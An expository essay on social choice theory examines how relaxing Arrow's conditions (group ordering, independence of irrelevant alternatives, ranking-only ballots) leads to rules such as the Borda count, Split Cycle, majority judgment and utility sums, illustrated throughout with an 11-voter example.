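*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) connects the top cycle and the uncovered set to the weaker demands on group preference. It lets the group have a different preference for each agenda, as long as a strict preference between two alternatives still holds when others are removed from the agenda. If each of these preferences must be fully transitive, the top cycle gives the shortest possible shortlists, as Georges Bordes observed in 1976. If they need only be quasi-transitive, the uncovered set gives the shortest possible shortlists, given one further condition on shortlists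 of two.

Neither function is path independent. If the 11 voters compare A with B first, A wins and then loses to C, but both functions keep all three when applied to A, B and C together. A committee that uses either function therefore has to compute the shortlist from the complete agenda. If it sorts the applications into piles first, it loses the protection against agenda-setting that Arrow wanted from a ranking.

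### Getting from a shortlist to a decision

A method for choosing a shortlist may fail to eliminate any alternatives. Suppose four voters rank three alternatives ABC, three rank them BCA, three CAB and one CBA. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 7 votes to 4. If an alternative needs eight votes to defeat another, all three remain undefeated. The top cycle and the uncovered set also include all three.

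If the ties are broken to get a full ranking, Arrow's theorem applies again. Suppose the original 11 voters have put B above C by the eight-vote rule and break the two ties by simple majority. This puts A above B and C above A, which recreates the cycle. Letting the chair break the ties gives the same cycle if the chair is one of the CAB voters.

Picking one winner from the shortlist is easier. The chair can choose between A and B, the voters can vote again, in which case A wins 7 to 4, or the group can draw lots. Each method needs its own justification, because the shortlist rule gives no reason to prefer either option.

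Weakening group ordering therefore works best where the group only has to produce a shortlist, as when a search committee sends three names to a president who makes the appointment. It can also suit decisions where doing nothing is acceptable, such as whether to amend a constitution. Where a decision can't wait, members who can block a change can decide the outcome. If a council of 11 needs eight votes to replace last year's tax rate, any four members who like that rate can keep it.

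## Letting other alternatives count

A group that needs a full ranking and can't limit its members' preferences can still give up independence by using a method such as plurality, instant runoff or the Borda count. Whether that is a fault depends on what independence is meant to protect, which is hard to establish because at least four conditions are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

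### Four conditions with one name

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | People's preferences about other alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y |
| Stability under withdrawal | An alternative drops out and the group applies the rule again | The group's ranking of the rest |
| Nash's condition | The set of options shrinks but still contains the chosen one | The choice |
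| Luce's condition | Other options appear or disappear | The ratio between the chances of choosing x and y |

Only Arrow's condition compares two sets of preferences over the same alternatives. The others hold preferences fixed and change the alternatives.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash used his own condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, to work out what two bargainers should agree on. Lahiri (1995) notes in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems* that Nash's condition is equivalent to "Arrow's choice axiom" when there is always exactly one choice. That axiom is different from the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

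In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce based a model of random choice on his condition, and Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) start from that model in building their own. A standard counterexample to the condition is a commuter who takes her car half the time and a red bus half the time. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, Luce's condition keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so she would take each of the three a third of the time, but it is more plausible that she would still drive half the time.

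### The dead candidate

Arrow introduced independence of irrelevant alternatives with an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. He then treated this as equivalent to a claim about two different sets of individual rankings. But nobody's preferences change when a candidate dies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The example seems to support stability under withdrawal instead. Bengt Hansson charged in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another. Blin (1976) also criticized Arrow for using an illustration unrelated to his condition, and thought "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name.

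Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991. On their reading, he had in mind a stronger requirement that implies his published condition, but he could not state it because his model has a single fixed set of alternatives.

*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rule satisfies Arrow's condition if it works for any list of candidates and withdrawals never change its ranking of those who remain. Suppose each voter ranks A and B in the same order in two profiles. If all the other candidates withdraw, the remaining ballots are identical, so the rule ranks A and B the same way in both cases. Since the withdrawals did not change that ranking, the rule must also have ranked A and B the same way in the original profiles. The converse fails if the rule can vary with the number of candidates. For example, a rule that copies voter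 1 when there are three candidates and voter 2 when there are two satisfies Arrow's condition on every list, but a withdrawal can reverse its ranking.

Anyone who accepts the lesson of the dead candidate must therefore accept Arrow's condition too. But the lesson is very demanding. Whichever alternative the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB) elect, one of the other two beats it in a majority vote, so the winner would change if the third withdrew. If a rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, this problem arises only in profiles without one. When there is a Condorcet winner, as Grofman observes in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, deleting other candidates doesn't affect the result.

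### What independence might protect

In 1963 Arrow gave another reason for his condition. A society can observe people's preferences only among the alternatives available to it, so he thought only those preferences should count. This justifies ignoring what American voters in 2000 thought of Abraham Lincoln, but not what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore. Gerry Mackie used this example to argue that Arrow's condition conflates two senses of "irrelevant". Preferences about Nader were as observable as any others, yet the condition excludes them from the comparison of Gore with Bush. A Borda count of these three candidates would use only observable preferences.

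A better argument concerns spoilers. Usher (2017), in *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, thinks the theorem is really about them, meaning candidates who can't win but whose presence switches the outcome between two others. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
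| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio voters had put Rubio last, Kasich would have won by 60 to 40. No one would have changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies independence must rank those two the same way in both cases.

Independence may also discourage strategic voting. The Borda count elects B from the 11 voters, by 13 points to A's 12. If two of the five ABC voters submit ACB instead, A wins with 12 points to B's 11 and C's 10. Iain McLean argues that voting methods should satisfy independence because without it they are open to "gross manipulability". Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that his scheme was for honest people. Two medieval advocates of the method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear an oath.

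The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem weakens McLean's argument by showing that no acceptable rule for electing one of three or more candidates is completely safe from misreporting. A designer can still reasonably object that the Borda count makes misreporting too easy. Burying a rival takes little skill, and in this example only two voters need to do it.

### What independence leaves out

The mathematician Donald Saari objects that independence discards the information that voters' preferences are transitive. An electorate in which eight of the 11 people had circular preferences could produce the same majorities as the running example. Saari thinks equal numbers of ABC, BCA and CAB voters should cancel out, because together they favour no alternative. Pairwise voting instead turns them into a cycle.

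Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, separates the cycle from the rest of the vote margins with a method that engineers use for currents in a circuit. A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1, so the average margin around the cycle is 3⅔. Subtracting this average from each margin leaves B ahead of A by ⅔, A ahead of C by 2⅔, and B ahead of C by 3⅓. These leads are in the ratio 1:4:5, as are the gaps between the Borda totals of 13 for B, 12 for A and 8 for C.

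However, one can accept the cancelling and still reject the Borda count. If two voters of each kind cancel out, three ABC voters and two BCA voters remain. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count still elects B, by 7 points to A's 6. To reach Saari's conclusion, we have to keep subtracting a circular component even though the remaining majorities contain no cycle, and it is much less obvious why we should.

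Mark Fleurbaey objects that whether a division of goods is fair can depend on preferences that independence excludes, even though independence allows a rule to consider other facts, such as who is rich. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and we want to know whether Bob should give Ann one of each. Ann will want the transfer and Bob will oppose it whatever their tastes in fruit, so their preferences between these two divisions don't help us decide whether it is fair.

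Suppose Ann and Bob both consider their current baskets equally good. Neither envies the other, and the transfer would make Bob envy Ann, which counts against it. Now suppose instead that Ann currently envies Bob, and that both would consider the baskets equally good after the transfer. The transfer would then remove the envy. Someone who cares about envy will judge the two cases differently, even though Ann and Bob have the same preferences about the transfer in both. The cases differ in how Ann and Bob feel about swapping baskets, which is a third alternative.

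Fleurbaey therefore recommends weak independence, a condition he credits to Hansson and Elisha Pazner. It allows the group's ranking of x and y to depend on people's preferences between the two and on which other alternatives each person finds exactly as good as x or y. This is enough to permit rules like the one described earlier, which converts each person's share into an equally good fraction of a reference bundle.

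Weak independence is useful for dividing goods, where every basket has many equivalents, but it doesn't help with the 11 voters. A voter who ranks A, B and C without ties finds nothing else exactly as good as A, so weak independence becomes the same requirement as Arrow's condition, and the impossibility still holds.

### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin's proposal works for ballots without ties. He accepts that a rule should prevent spoilers, but argues that independence is stronger than necessary for this and prevents the group from taking account of how strongly people feel. His example has 100 voters and gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places:

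| Profile | x | y | z | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rank x over z over y; 55 rank y over x over z | 245 | 210 | 145 | x over y over z |
| 45 rank x over y over z; 55 rank y over x over z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y over x over z |

The collective ranking of x and y reverses even though no voter has changed her mind about them, which independence forbids. It reverses because the 45 voters no longer put z between x and y. Vote splitting plays no part, since nobody ranks z first. Maskin takes z's earlier position as evidence that those 45 voters preferred x to y more strongly.

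To justify this, he imagines an observer who can't see a voter's utilities for x, y and z and so treats them as random. The observer's probabilities are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the names x, y and z would not change them. If the three utilities are r > t > s, the gap between x and y is r − s when z is between them, r − t when z is below both, and t − s when z is above both. Exchangeability makes each set of three values equally likely in all these cases, so the expected gap is larger when z is in between. For example, if the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap is ½ with z in between and ¼ otherwise.

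As Maskin argues, the assumption is reasonable for someone who adopts a rule long before knowing what it will be used for. It is less reasonable once the alternatives are known. If everyone can see that z is nearly the same as y, a ballot ranking x over z over y is little evidence of how strongly the voter prefers x to y. The inference also concerns averages, so it can be wrong about any particular voter. One may also doubt that strength of preference should matter in an election at all. Maskin replies that it would still matter in welfare economics, which Arrow's framework also covers.

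His modified condition allows the group to use this evidence but no more. The group must rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person

- ranks x and y the same way in both, and
- has the same number of alternatives between them in both.

Plurality violates the condition in the Republican example, because Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump on the ballots of the 25% who move him from first place to last. Instant runoff violates it in a similar example.

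Maskin says that this prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate whom some voters move from the bottom of their ballots to the top. Under the Borda count, each such move takes one point from every other candidate, so it can't change their order. By Usher's broader definition, the Borda count does have spoilers. In the example with 11 voters, C finishes last, but without C, A would beat B by 7 to 4.

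### Why the condition leads to the Borda count

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies his modified condition together with the following:

- It accepts every profile of rankings without ties.
- It treats voters alike and alternatives alike.
- It is positively responsive, so a move towards x breaks a tie in x's favour.
- It is consistent across groups. If separate parts of the population get the same strict group ranking, the alternative at the top of it also comes top for the whole population.
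- It is continuous, so gradual changes in the shares of voters can't reverse the order of two alternatives without passing through a tie.

Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship then follow. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, so that only the share holding each ranking matters.

Part of the proof applies to the running example, where a third of the voters have ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. If the group ranked A above B, we could rename A as B, B as C and C as A. This would change only which voters hold which ballots, so the group would now have to rank B above C. Renaming again would put C above A, which completes a cycle. Ranking B above A would also lead to a cycle, so A and B must tie.

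ABC and CAB voters both put A one place above B, while BCA voters put B two places above A. The modified condition therefore makes A and B tie whenever exactly a third of the voters have BCA, however the others divide between ABC and CAB. Positive responsiveness means that B beats A if the BCA share is larger. Four of the 11 voters have BCA, just over 36%, so B comes above A. The same test puts both A and B above C, which gives the Borda ranking. For other profiles, Maskin breaks the electorate into symmetrical groups of this kind and combines them using consistency and continuity.

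If ABC, BCA and CAB were the only permitted ballots, we could tell how far apart a voter ranks A and B just from knowing that she prefers A. Maskin's condition would then be the same as Arrow's, and the Borda count would satisfy it. Nor could any voter gain by misreporting, since burying B requires the ballot ACB, which isn't permitted.

The theorem leaves open how one voter's preference should weigh against another's. Under the Borda count, one person who puts x two places above y exactly balances two people who put y one place above x. Maskin points out that such comparisons emerge from his conditions in combination, though none of the conditions mentions them. Anyone who thinks Arrow was right to avoid interpersonal comparisons will want to know which condition introduces them.

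### Other rules that the weaker condition allows

Consistency across groups is needed to single out the Borda count. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs other rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition, treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, respect unanimity, and respond positively and smoothly to votes.

Maskin gives the formula for one of Gendler's rules, which amounts to a Borda count with unequally weighted ballots. ABC, BCA and CAB form one family of ballots, and ACB, CBA and BAC form the other. Each ballot's weight is 6 plus its family's share of all ballots. All 11 ballots in the running example belong to the same family, so the rule agrees with the Borda count. Suppose instead that 54 voters have ABC, 36 have BCA and 10 have ACB. The Borda count elects A by 128 points to 126. Gendler's rule weights the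 first 90 ballots at 6.9 each and the last ten at 6.1, so B wins by 869.4 to 867.2.

The example shows that intensity alone does not lead to the Borda count, though it is hard to imagine anyone defending a rule that gives a ballot more weight because other people's ballots run in the same direction around a circle. Gendler also gives such rules for large enough finite electorates. However, he proves that if the electorate is finite and only ABC, BCA and CAB are permitted, the modified condition and equal treatment of voters and candidates force the Borda count, even without positive responsiveness.

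Maskin left open whether his theorem holds for a finite number of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend it to that case in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*. They replace continuity with the requirement that the rule not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

Young, in *Optimal Group Decisions*, weakens independence differently and derives a method that goes back to Condorcet. It chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. His condition protects only alternatives next to each other in the group ranking, whose order must stay the same when the others are removed. For the 11 voters, ABC agrees with 7 + 9 + 5 = 21 preferences, more than any other ranking, so Young's method puts A above B, whereas Maskin's version of independence leads to B above A. A designer who considers Arrow's condition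 slightly too strong therefore can't tell from that alone which rule to use.

### A standard that depends on the context

Holliday and Kelley try to keep more of Arrow's idea. In their model, x's advantage over y depends only on how people rank those two, as Arrow wanted. But x ranks above y only if that advantage exceeds a standard, which may depend on the rest of the profile. They compare this to tallness, since whether a person counts as tall depends on who else is in the group.

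Suppose two of three voters prefer A to B, and all three put C last. It is reasonable to rank A above B. Now suppose the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three still prefer A to B, but the profile is symmetrical, so no alternative can come out ahead. The same two-to-one majority is enough to rank A above B in the first case but not in the second. Arrow's independence condition amounts to requiring the same standard for ranking A above B wherever voters place C.

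The standard is never below zero, and A's advantage over B is the negative of B's over A. A change in people's other preferences can therefore turn a verdict for A over B into no verdict, but never into a verdict for B over A. The Borda count lacks this property. In Maskin's example, changes involving only z reversed the order of x and y.

One rule that fits the model is Split Cycle, which Holliday developed with Eric Pacuit. It works in two steps:

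1. In each majority cycle, find the majority with the smallest margin.
2. Discard all the majorities found in this way. Those that remain count as defeats.

Among the 11 voters, the smallest margin in the cycle is C's over A. The rule discards that majority, so A defeats B, B defeats C, and neither A nor C defeats the other. A wins because it is the only undefeated alternative. In the model's terms, A's advantage over B is 3, which exceeds the standard of 1, the smallest margin in the chain of majorities from B through C back to A. C's advantage over A is 1, below its standard of 3.

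In the other profile of 11 voters from the previous section, with four ABC, three BCA, three CAB and one CBA, A still beats B by 7 to 4, but all three margins in the cycle are now 3. Split Cycle therefore discards all three majorities and nobody is defeated, so the 7–4 majority is no longer enough for A to defeat B.

The model doesn't solve the problem of requiring a full group ranking. In 1987 Nicholas Baigent showed that if a rule satisfies weak Pareto and always produces a ranking, somebody still has a veto even when independence is weakened to a ban on reversals. He stated the theorem for three or more alternatives, but Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly later showed that it needs at least four. Holliday and Kelley therefore relax group ordering as well. Split Cycle avoids cycles but isn't transitive, as the missing verdict between A and C shows.

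It also gives up path independence, Arrow's reason for wanting a ranking. Holliday and Kelley reply that path independence can be unfair. The 11 voters end with C if they start with A against B, so path independence would require C to win when they consider all three together. B's supporters could fairly complain, because B beats C by 9 to 2.

### Measuring the violations

All these conditions are pass-or-fail, so a rule that violates independence once in a million elections fails just like one that violates it every time. Sana and colleagues propose two scores between 0 and 1 that measure how a rule performs on a particular profile.

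One score, named after independence, measures how stable the group ranking is when a candidate withdraws. It is computed by removing each candidate in turn, applying the rule again, and counting how many swaps of neighbours separate the new ranking from the old one. Dividing the average number of swaps by the number needed for a complete reversal, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the score. The other score extends unanimity to majorities. It depends on the pair of candidates whose order in the group ranking has the least support among voters. If a share M of voters agrees with that order, the score is M/(1 − M), or 1 if M is at least a half.

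They applied both scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections, in which voters rank candidates and each ward usually elects three or four councillors. They report figures for a ward in Renfrewshire in 2022, with five candidates:

| Rule | Stability | Agreement with majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of the top two | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of the top three | 0.90 | 0.75 |
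| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Scotland uses the single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff for electing several people. A score of 0.44 means that only about 31% of voters agreed with how the rule ordered some pair. But all five rules put the same candidate first, so they differ only in the lower places. Across the full set of elections, the Borda count most often had the highest score on both measures. It also did well on artificial profiles that Sana and colleagues generated from a model of candidates' strengths.

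These results are encouraging for the Borda count, but it isn't always the more stable rule. For the 11 voters, it scores 0.33 for stability and 0.57 for agreement, against 0.67 and 0.83 for plurality. The comparison also leaves out Split Cycle and similar methods. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that turning the single transferable vote into a ranking is somewhat artificial, since its purpose is to elect a group. They add that stability and agreement with majorities may conflict with representing minorities. The voters and parties were also responding to the existing system. Under a Borda count, some voters would have ranked their favourite's rivals insincerely low, and parties might have nominated different candidates.

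### What the relaxations cost

The Borda count is most vulnerable at the nomination stage. Suppose A's supporters nominate D, the inferior copy of A from the previous section. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A now gets 23 points, B 17, C 14 and D 12. A lost by one point before D entered and now wins by six, although no voter has changed her mind about A, B or C. The five ABC voters now rank A two places above B, but only because D is in between. By Maskin's inference, the wider gap would indicate a stronger preference, but here it plainly doesn't.

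Other rules resist this better. Ranked Pairs, which Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. For the 11 voters, it accepts B over C and A over B and skips C over A, which gives the ranking ABC. Zavist and Tideman report in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (1989) that copying a candidate does not materially change this rule's result except in a small range of cases, which a special tie-break eliminates.

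| Change to the 11 voters' election | Borda count | Ranked Pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B wins | A wins | A wins |
| D, the copy of A, joins | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| C withdraws | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| B withdraws | C wins | C wins | C wins |

Ranked Pairs gives a full ranking, but it can reverse the order of two alternatives when no voter has changed their mind about them. Here it puts A above C, but it would put C above A if the four BCA voters changed to CBA. Split Cycle avoids this reversal by leaving A and C unranked against each other before the change, which is awkward for a committee that needs a complete order. Weak independence also has a practical drawback, because the group has to find out which bundles of goods each person considers equally good, and ordinary ballots don't record this.

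The Borda count gives a committee a full ranking from simple ballots, but the committee has to decide who may nominate and whether two proposals are different enough to count separately. Whoever makes those decisions can sometimes choose the winner.

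## Collecting grades or utilities as well as rankings

A designer could ask voters how strong their preferences are instead of inferring this from rankings. This offers a way around Arrow's theorem, but only if one person's answers can be compared with another's.

### Sen's framework

In 1970 Amartya Sen generalised Arrow's framework so that each person supplies a utility function, which assigns every alternative a number representing how good it is for her. The rule still produces a group ranking, and Arrow's conditions need little rewording. The rule must accept every combination of utility functions. Independence now means that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on the numbers people give to x and y.

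Suppose the 11 voters rate the alternatives from 0 to 10:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with ABC | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 with BCA | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 with CAB | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 40 |

B has the highest total rating. If the ABC voters lower their rating of B to 2, A wins by 60 to 50, although nobody's ranking has changed. If the BCA voters then double all their ratings, B wins again, by 90 to 60.

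The first change might reflect a real change of feeling, while the second might be like switching from inches to centimetres. In Sen's framework, the designer has to decide which changes of scale carry no meaning, and the rule must give the same group ranking before and after any of them.

### Why strength of preference is not enough

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds when utility is cardinal but not interpersonally comparable. This means we can compare the sizes of one person's gains with each other, but not with anyone else's. We can multiply each person's ratings by any positive number and add any number to them, using different numbers for different people, without changing what the ratings mean.

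For example, one of the ABC voters rates A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0. Doubling her ratings and subtracting 10 gives 10, 2 and −10, which mean the same thing, so the group ranking must stay the same. If she then raises her rating of C from −10 to 0, the group's ranking of A and B can't change, by independence. The group must therefore rank A and B the same way whether she rates them 10 and 6 or 10 and 2.

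The same steps can turn any two ratings that put A above B into any other two that do. The rule can therefore use only each person's ranking of A and B, so Arrow's original theorem applies. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three measurements. Under independence, the rule can use only two from each person.

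A designer could use the third measurement by rescaling each voter's ratings so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 10. Doubling all of one's ratings would then not change the result. But if the ABC voters had rated C at 5, rescaling would turn their 10, 6 and 5 into 10, 2 and 0, and A would win although nobody had changed their rating of A or B. Rescaling therefore violates independence. It also assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally for everyone, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

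### What the sum and the worst-off rule need

Several kinds of interpersonal comparison are enough to escape the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule for each:

| What is comparable between people | Changes of scale that carry no meaning | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number; adding a different number for each person | Rank by the sum of utilities |
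| Levels | Any change that preserves order, if it is the same for everyone | Rank by the utility of the worst-off person |
| Being above or below a zero point | Any change that preserves order and keeps zero fixed, even if it differs between people | Rank by how few people are below zero, with one person breaking ties |

Comparing options by the sum of voters' ratings requires that gains and losses be comparable between voters. Choosing B over A gives the BCA voters 40 points in total and takes 30 from the others. Adding a constant to one voter's ratings doesn't change these differences, but doubling her ratings does.

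A rule that favours the worst off needs comparable levels. In the example, each alternative gets a 0 from at least one voter, so the simplest version, maximin, ties all three. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person under each alternative, then the third, and so on. It ranks B over A over C, because two voters are at 0 under B, four under A and five under C. Lowering the ABC voters' rating of B to 2 doesn't change this ranking. But if the BCA voters add one point to each of their ratings, A comes first, because it is now the only alternative that leaves nobody at 0. The same change adds 4 to every total, so the sum still ranks B first.

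Cubing every rating preserves the order of all the levels, so leximin still chooses B, but the sum now chooses A, by 5,250 to 5,080.

The choice of comparisons largely determines the rule. d'Aspremont and Gevers assume independence, equal treatment of people, and a stronger Pareto condition under which a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. If only gains are comparable, the sum is the only rule that meets these conditions. If only levels are comparable, leximin is the only rule that meets them and also gives no influence to people who are indifferent between all the alternatives and does not always favour the best off.

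Both rules have serious drawbacks. The sum ignores how utility is distributed. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of someone whose handicap means she gets less enjoyment from any income. Maximising the sum would give her a smaller share of the money. Leximin would accept large losses for everyone else to give the worst-off person a tiny gain. Roberts (2006) finds that even if both gains and levels are comparable, the possible rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues.

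Independence also continues to exclude other kinds of information. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) set out a theorem that if a rule accepts every utility profile, satisfies independence, and treats two alternatives as equally good whenever each person is equally well off under both, it can depend only on utilities. They defend this by arguing that a change that makes nobody better off is an empty gesture. But such a rule can't depend on whether Ann or Bob envies the other's fruit.

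### Where the numbers could come from

Maskin doubts that anyone can measure strength of preference. We can test whether a voter prefers A to B by offering her the choice. The only comparable test for utilities uses lotteries. We could offer a voter who ranks A first, B second and C third either B for certain or a gamble between A and C. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of A, we put B at 6 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 10.

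Maskin objects that this measures her attitude to risk, not how strongly she prefers one alternative to another. A cautious voter might accept only a gamble with a 90% chance of A, and B would then get a 9 from her even if she cared no more about it. He also doubts that attitudes to risk should matter morally in an election, where the alternatives are candidates, not gambles. Lotteries also provide only non-comparable cardinal utilities, because each voter's 0 and 10 are arbitrary, so Arrow's impossibility still holds.

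Sen replies to this kind of scepticism that comparisons can be useful without being precise. We can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's utilities on one exact scale. The 11 voters' ratings also leave room for error. B's supporters rate it a total of 40 points above A, and the others rate it a total of 30 points below A. B therefore has the larger sum, and the whole ranking of B over A over C holds, as long as no voter's point is worth a third more than another's.

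Sen also argues that the numbers need not measure feelings. People in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small things, and a measure of pleasure would then understate their deprivation. A planner could instead compare people's resources, or what they are able to do with them. This is a good reply for someone evaluating economic policy, who can observe incomes and disabilities, but it doesn't help a committee choosing its chair, because a member's income doesn't show how strongly she prefers one candidate to another.

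### Grades and medians

Voters could also provide comparisons by grading each alternative as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. These grades have an order, but nobody has to assume that the step from poor to acceptable is as large as the step from good to excellent.

With an odd number of voters, an alternative's median grade is the one in the middle when all its grades are listed in order. Ranking alternatives by their median grades satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades:

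- **Unrestricted domain:** every combination of grades has medians.
- **Group ordering:** the grades are in a fixed order, so the medians are too.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone gives x a higher grade than y, x has the higher median.
- **Independence:** the medians of x and y depend only on the grades given to x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** suppose one voter grades A good and B poor, and everyone else does the reverse. B then has the higher median, so that voter is not a dictator.

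Independence holds only in its restated form. With the 11 voters' ratings as grades, B's median is 6 and the medians of A and C are both 5. If the ABC voters lower B's grade to 2, B's median falls to 2 and B drops from first place to last, although no voter's ranking has changed. This violates Arrow's original condition but not the restated one, because B's grades have changed.

Majority judgment, from *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007), adds a tie-breaking rule. When two alternatives have the same median, it removes one copy of that grade from each and finds the medians again, using the lower of the two middle grades if the number left is even. With the original ratings, removing a 5 from both A and C leaves A with a median of 5 and C with a median of 0, so the ranking is B over A over C. Only alternatives with identical sets of grades remain tied,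 and the ranking of two alternatives still depends only on their own grades. With only two grades, approve and disapprove, majority judgment is the same as approval voting.

Balinski and Laraki take their main argument for the median from the statistician Francis Galton. A majority would consider any grade above the median too high, and a majority would consider any grade below it too low. However, a majority can still disagree with the ranking that the median grades produce. After the ABC voters lower B's grade to 2, the median method ranks C above B, with median grades of 5 and 2, although nine of the 11 voters prefer B to C.

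### Whether people use grades alike

The median method avoids Arrow's theorem only if people mean roughly the same thing by their grades. Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* that when they don't, the results may not reflect any collective sense of better and worse. If people's thresholds for awarding a grade can differ widely, a list of grades contains no more information than a list of rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

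In the example with 11 voters, suppose that the scale goes up to 20 and that, after the ABC voters have lowered B to 2, the four BCA voters double their ratings because they are generous graders. C's median rises from 5 to 10, so C wins, although those four voters feel the same as before.

Balinski and Laraki accept the condition. They prove that no grading method that meets their basic requirements works if only the order of each judge's grades has meaning, and they conclude that judges need a "common language". The remaining disagreement is about whether people have one. In 2006 Balinski and Laraki tested their method at a wine competition in the Bordeaux region, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, tasted 1,247 wines and could use five grades from excellent to mediocre. A preliminary evaluation concluded that the method distinguished the wines correctly by the usual aims of such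 competitions. But 97% of the grades fell in three of the five levels, and judges who avoided the same extremes may still have had different thresholds for "good".

Shared grading standards can make a group less accurate. Morreau and Lyon (2016) found this in *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence*, which simulated groups of physicians who use grades to work out the facts of a case. Morreau's later *Supergrading* describes a method that uses differences in standards to separate more items from one another. If one examiner passes nearly every essay and another passes very few, their grades together sort the essays into more levels than either examiner's grades could alone. These results concern tasks in which grades are evidence about something the graders are trying to find out, and they do not provide a way to compare how strongly voters feel.

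Arrow came to see promise in grades. In the Center for Election Science's 2012 *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, he described voters sorting candidates into three or four classes, such as very good, good and bad. He said that his theorem did not cover this kind of grading and that grading "changes the nature of voting" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Exaggeration

Even voters who understand a scale in the same way may not use it honestly. Maskin considers dishonest reporting a greater problem for utilities than for rankings, because with utilities it arises even when there are only two alternatives. Under majority rule, a voter choosing between A and B can't gain by misreporting. If the group adds up ratings, a voter whose true ratings are 10 and 6 does better by reporting 10 and 0. If everyone exaggerates in this way, the sum gives the same result as a majority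 vote, and the information about strength of preference is lost.

Balinski and Laraki reply that the median limits what voters can achieve by exaggerating. As with the median peak on a line, a voter has no reason to misreport if she wants an alternative's final grade to be as close as possible to the one she thinks it deserves. Under averaging, she could gain by exaggerating. With 11 voters, all 11 may be able to raise the average and all 11 may be able to lower it, a total of 22 opportunities. With the median, the total is never more than 12.

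This protection is weaker when voters care about who wins rather than about each grade. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading method of their kind can then remove every incentive to misreport. With the original ratings, the ABC voters want A to beat B. If the group adds up ratings, two of them can make A win by lowering B from 6 to 0, which reduces B's total to 58 against A's 60. If the group uses the median, it takes four of the five. The median would therefore give some protection against a few dishonest judges at a wine competition, but not much against a party that can tell all its supporters how to grade.

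## Choosing once from a fixed set, or by lottery

Arrow asked for a full ranking because a group may not know in advance which alternatives will be available. Denicolò (1989), in *Fixed Agenda Social Choice Theory*, describes Arrow's problem as finding a rule that selects something from every non-empty subset of the alternatives. A committee that will choose once, from A, B and C, needs an answer for only one of those subsets.

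Le Breton and Weymark state Arrow's theorem for choices instead of rankings, which shows how much this changes. Two of the conditions link one choice to another:

- **Arrow's choice axiom** keeps people's preferences fixed and changes the set. If some of the group's choices from a large set are still available in a smaller one, the group must choose exactly those from the smaller set.
- **Independence of infeasible alternatives** keeps the set fixed and changes people's preferences. The choice may depend only on their preferences among the available alternatives.

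A rule that must handle all preferences and all sets of two or three alternatives can't satisfy both of these conditions along with weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. When there is only one set, the choice axiom holds trivially because there are no choices from different sets to compare, and the other condition holds because every alternative is available. The Borda count then satisfies the remaining conditions. With 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB), it elects B. It would elect A if C were missing, but the group never has to choose between A and B alone.

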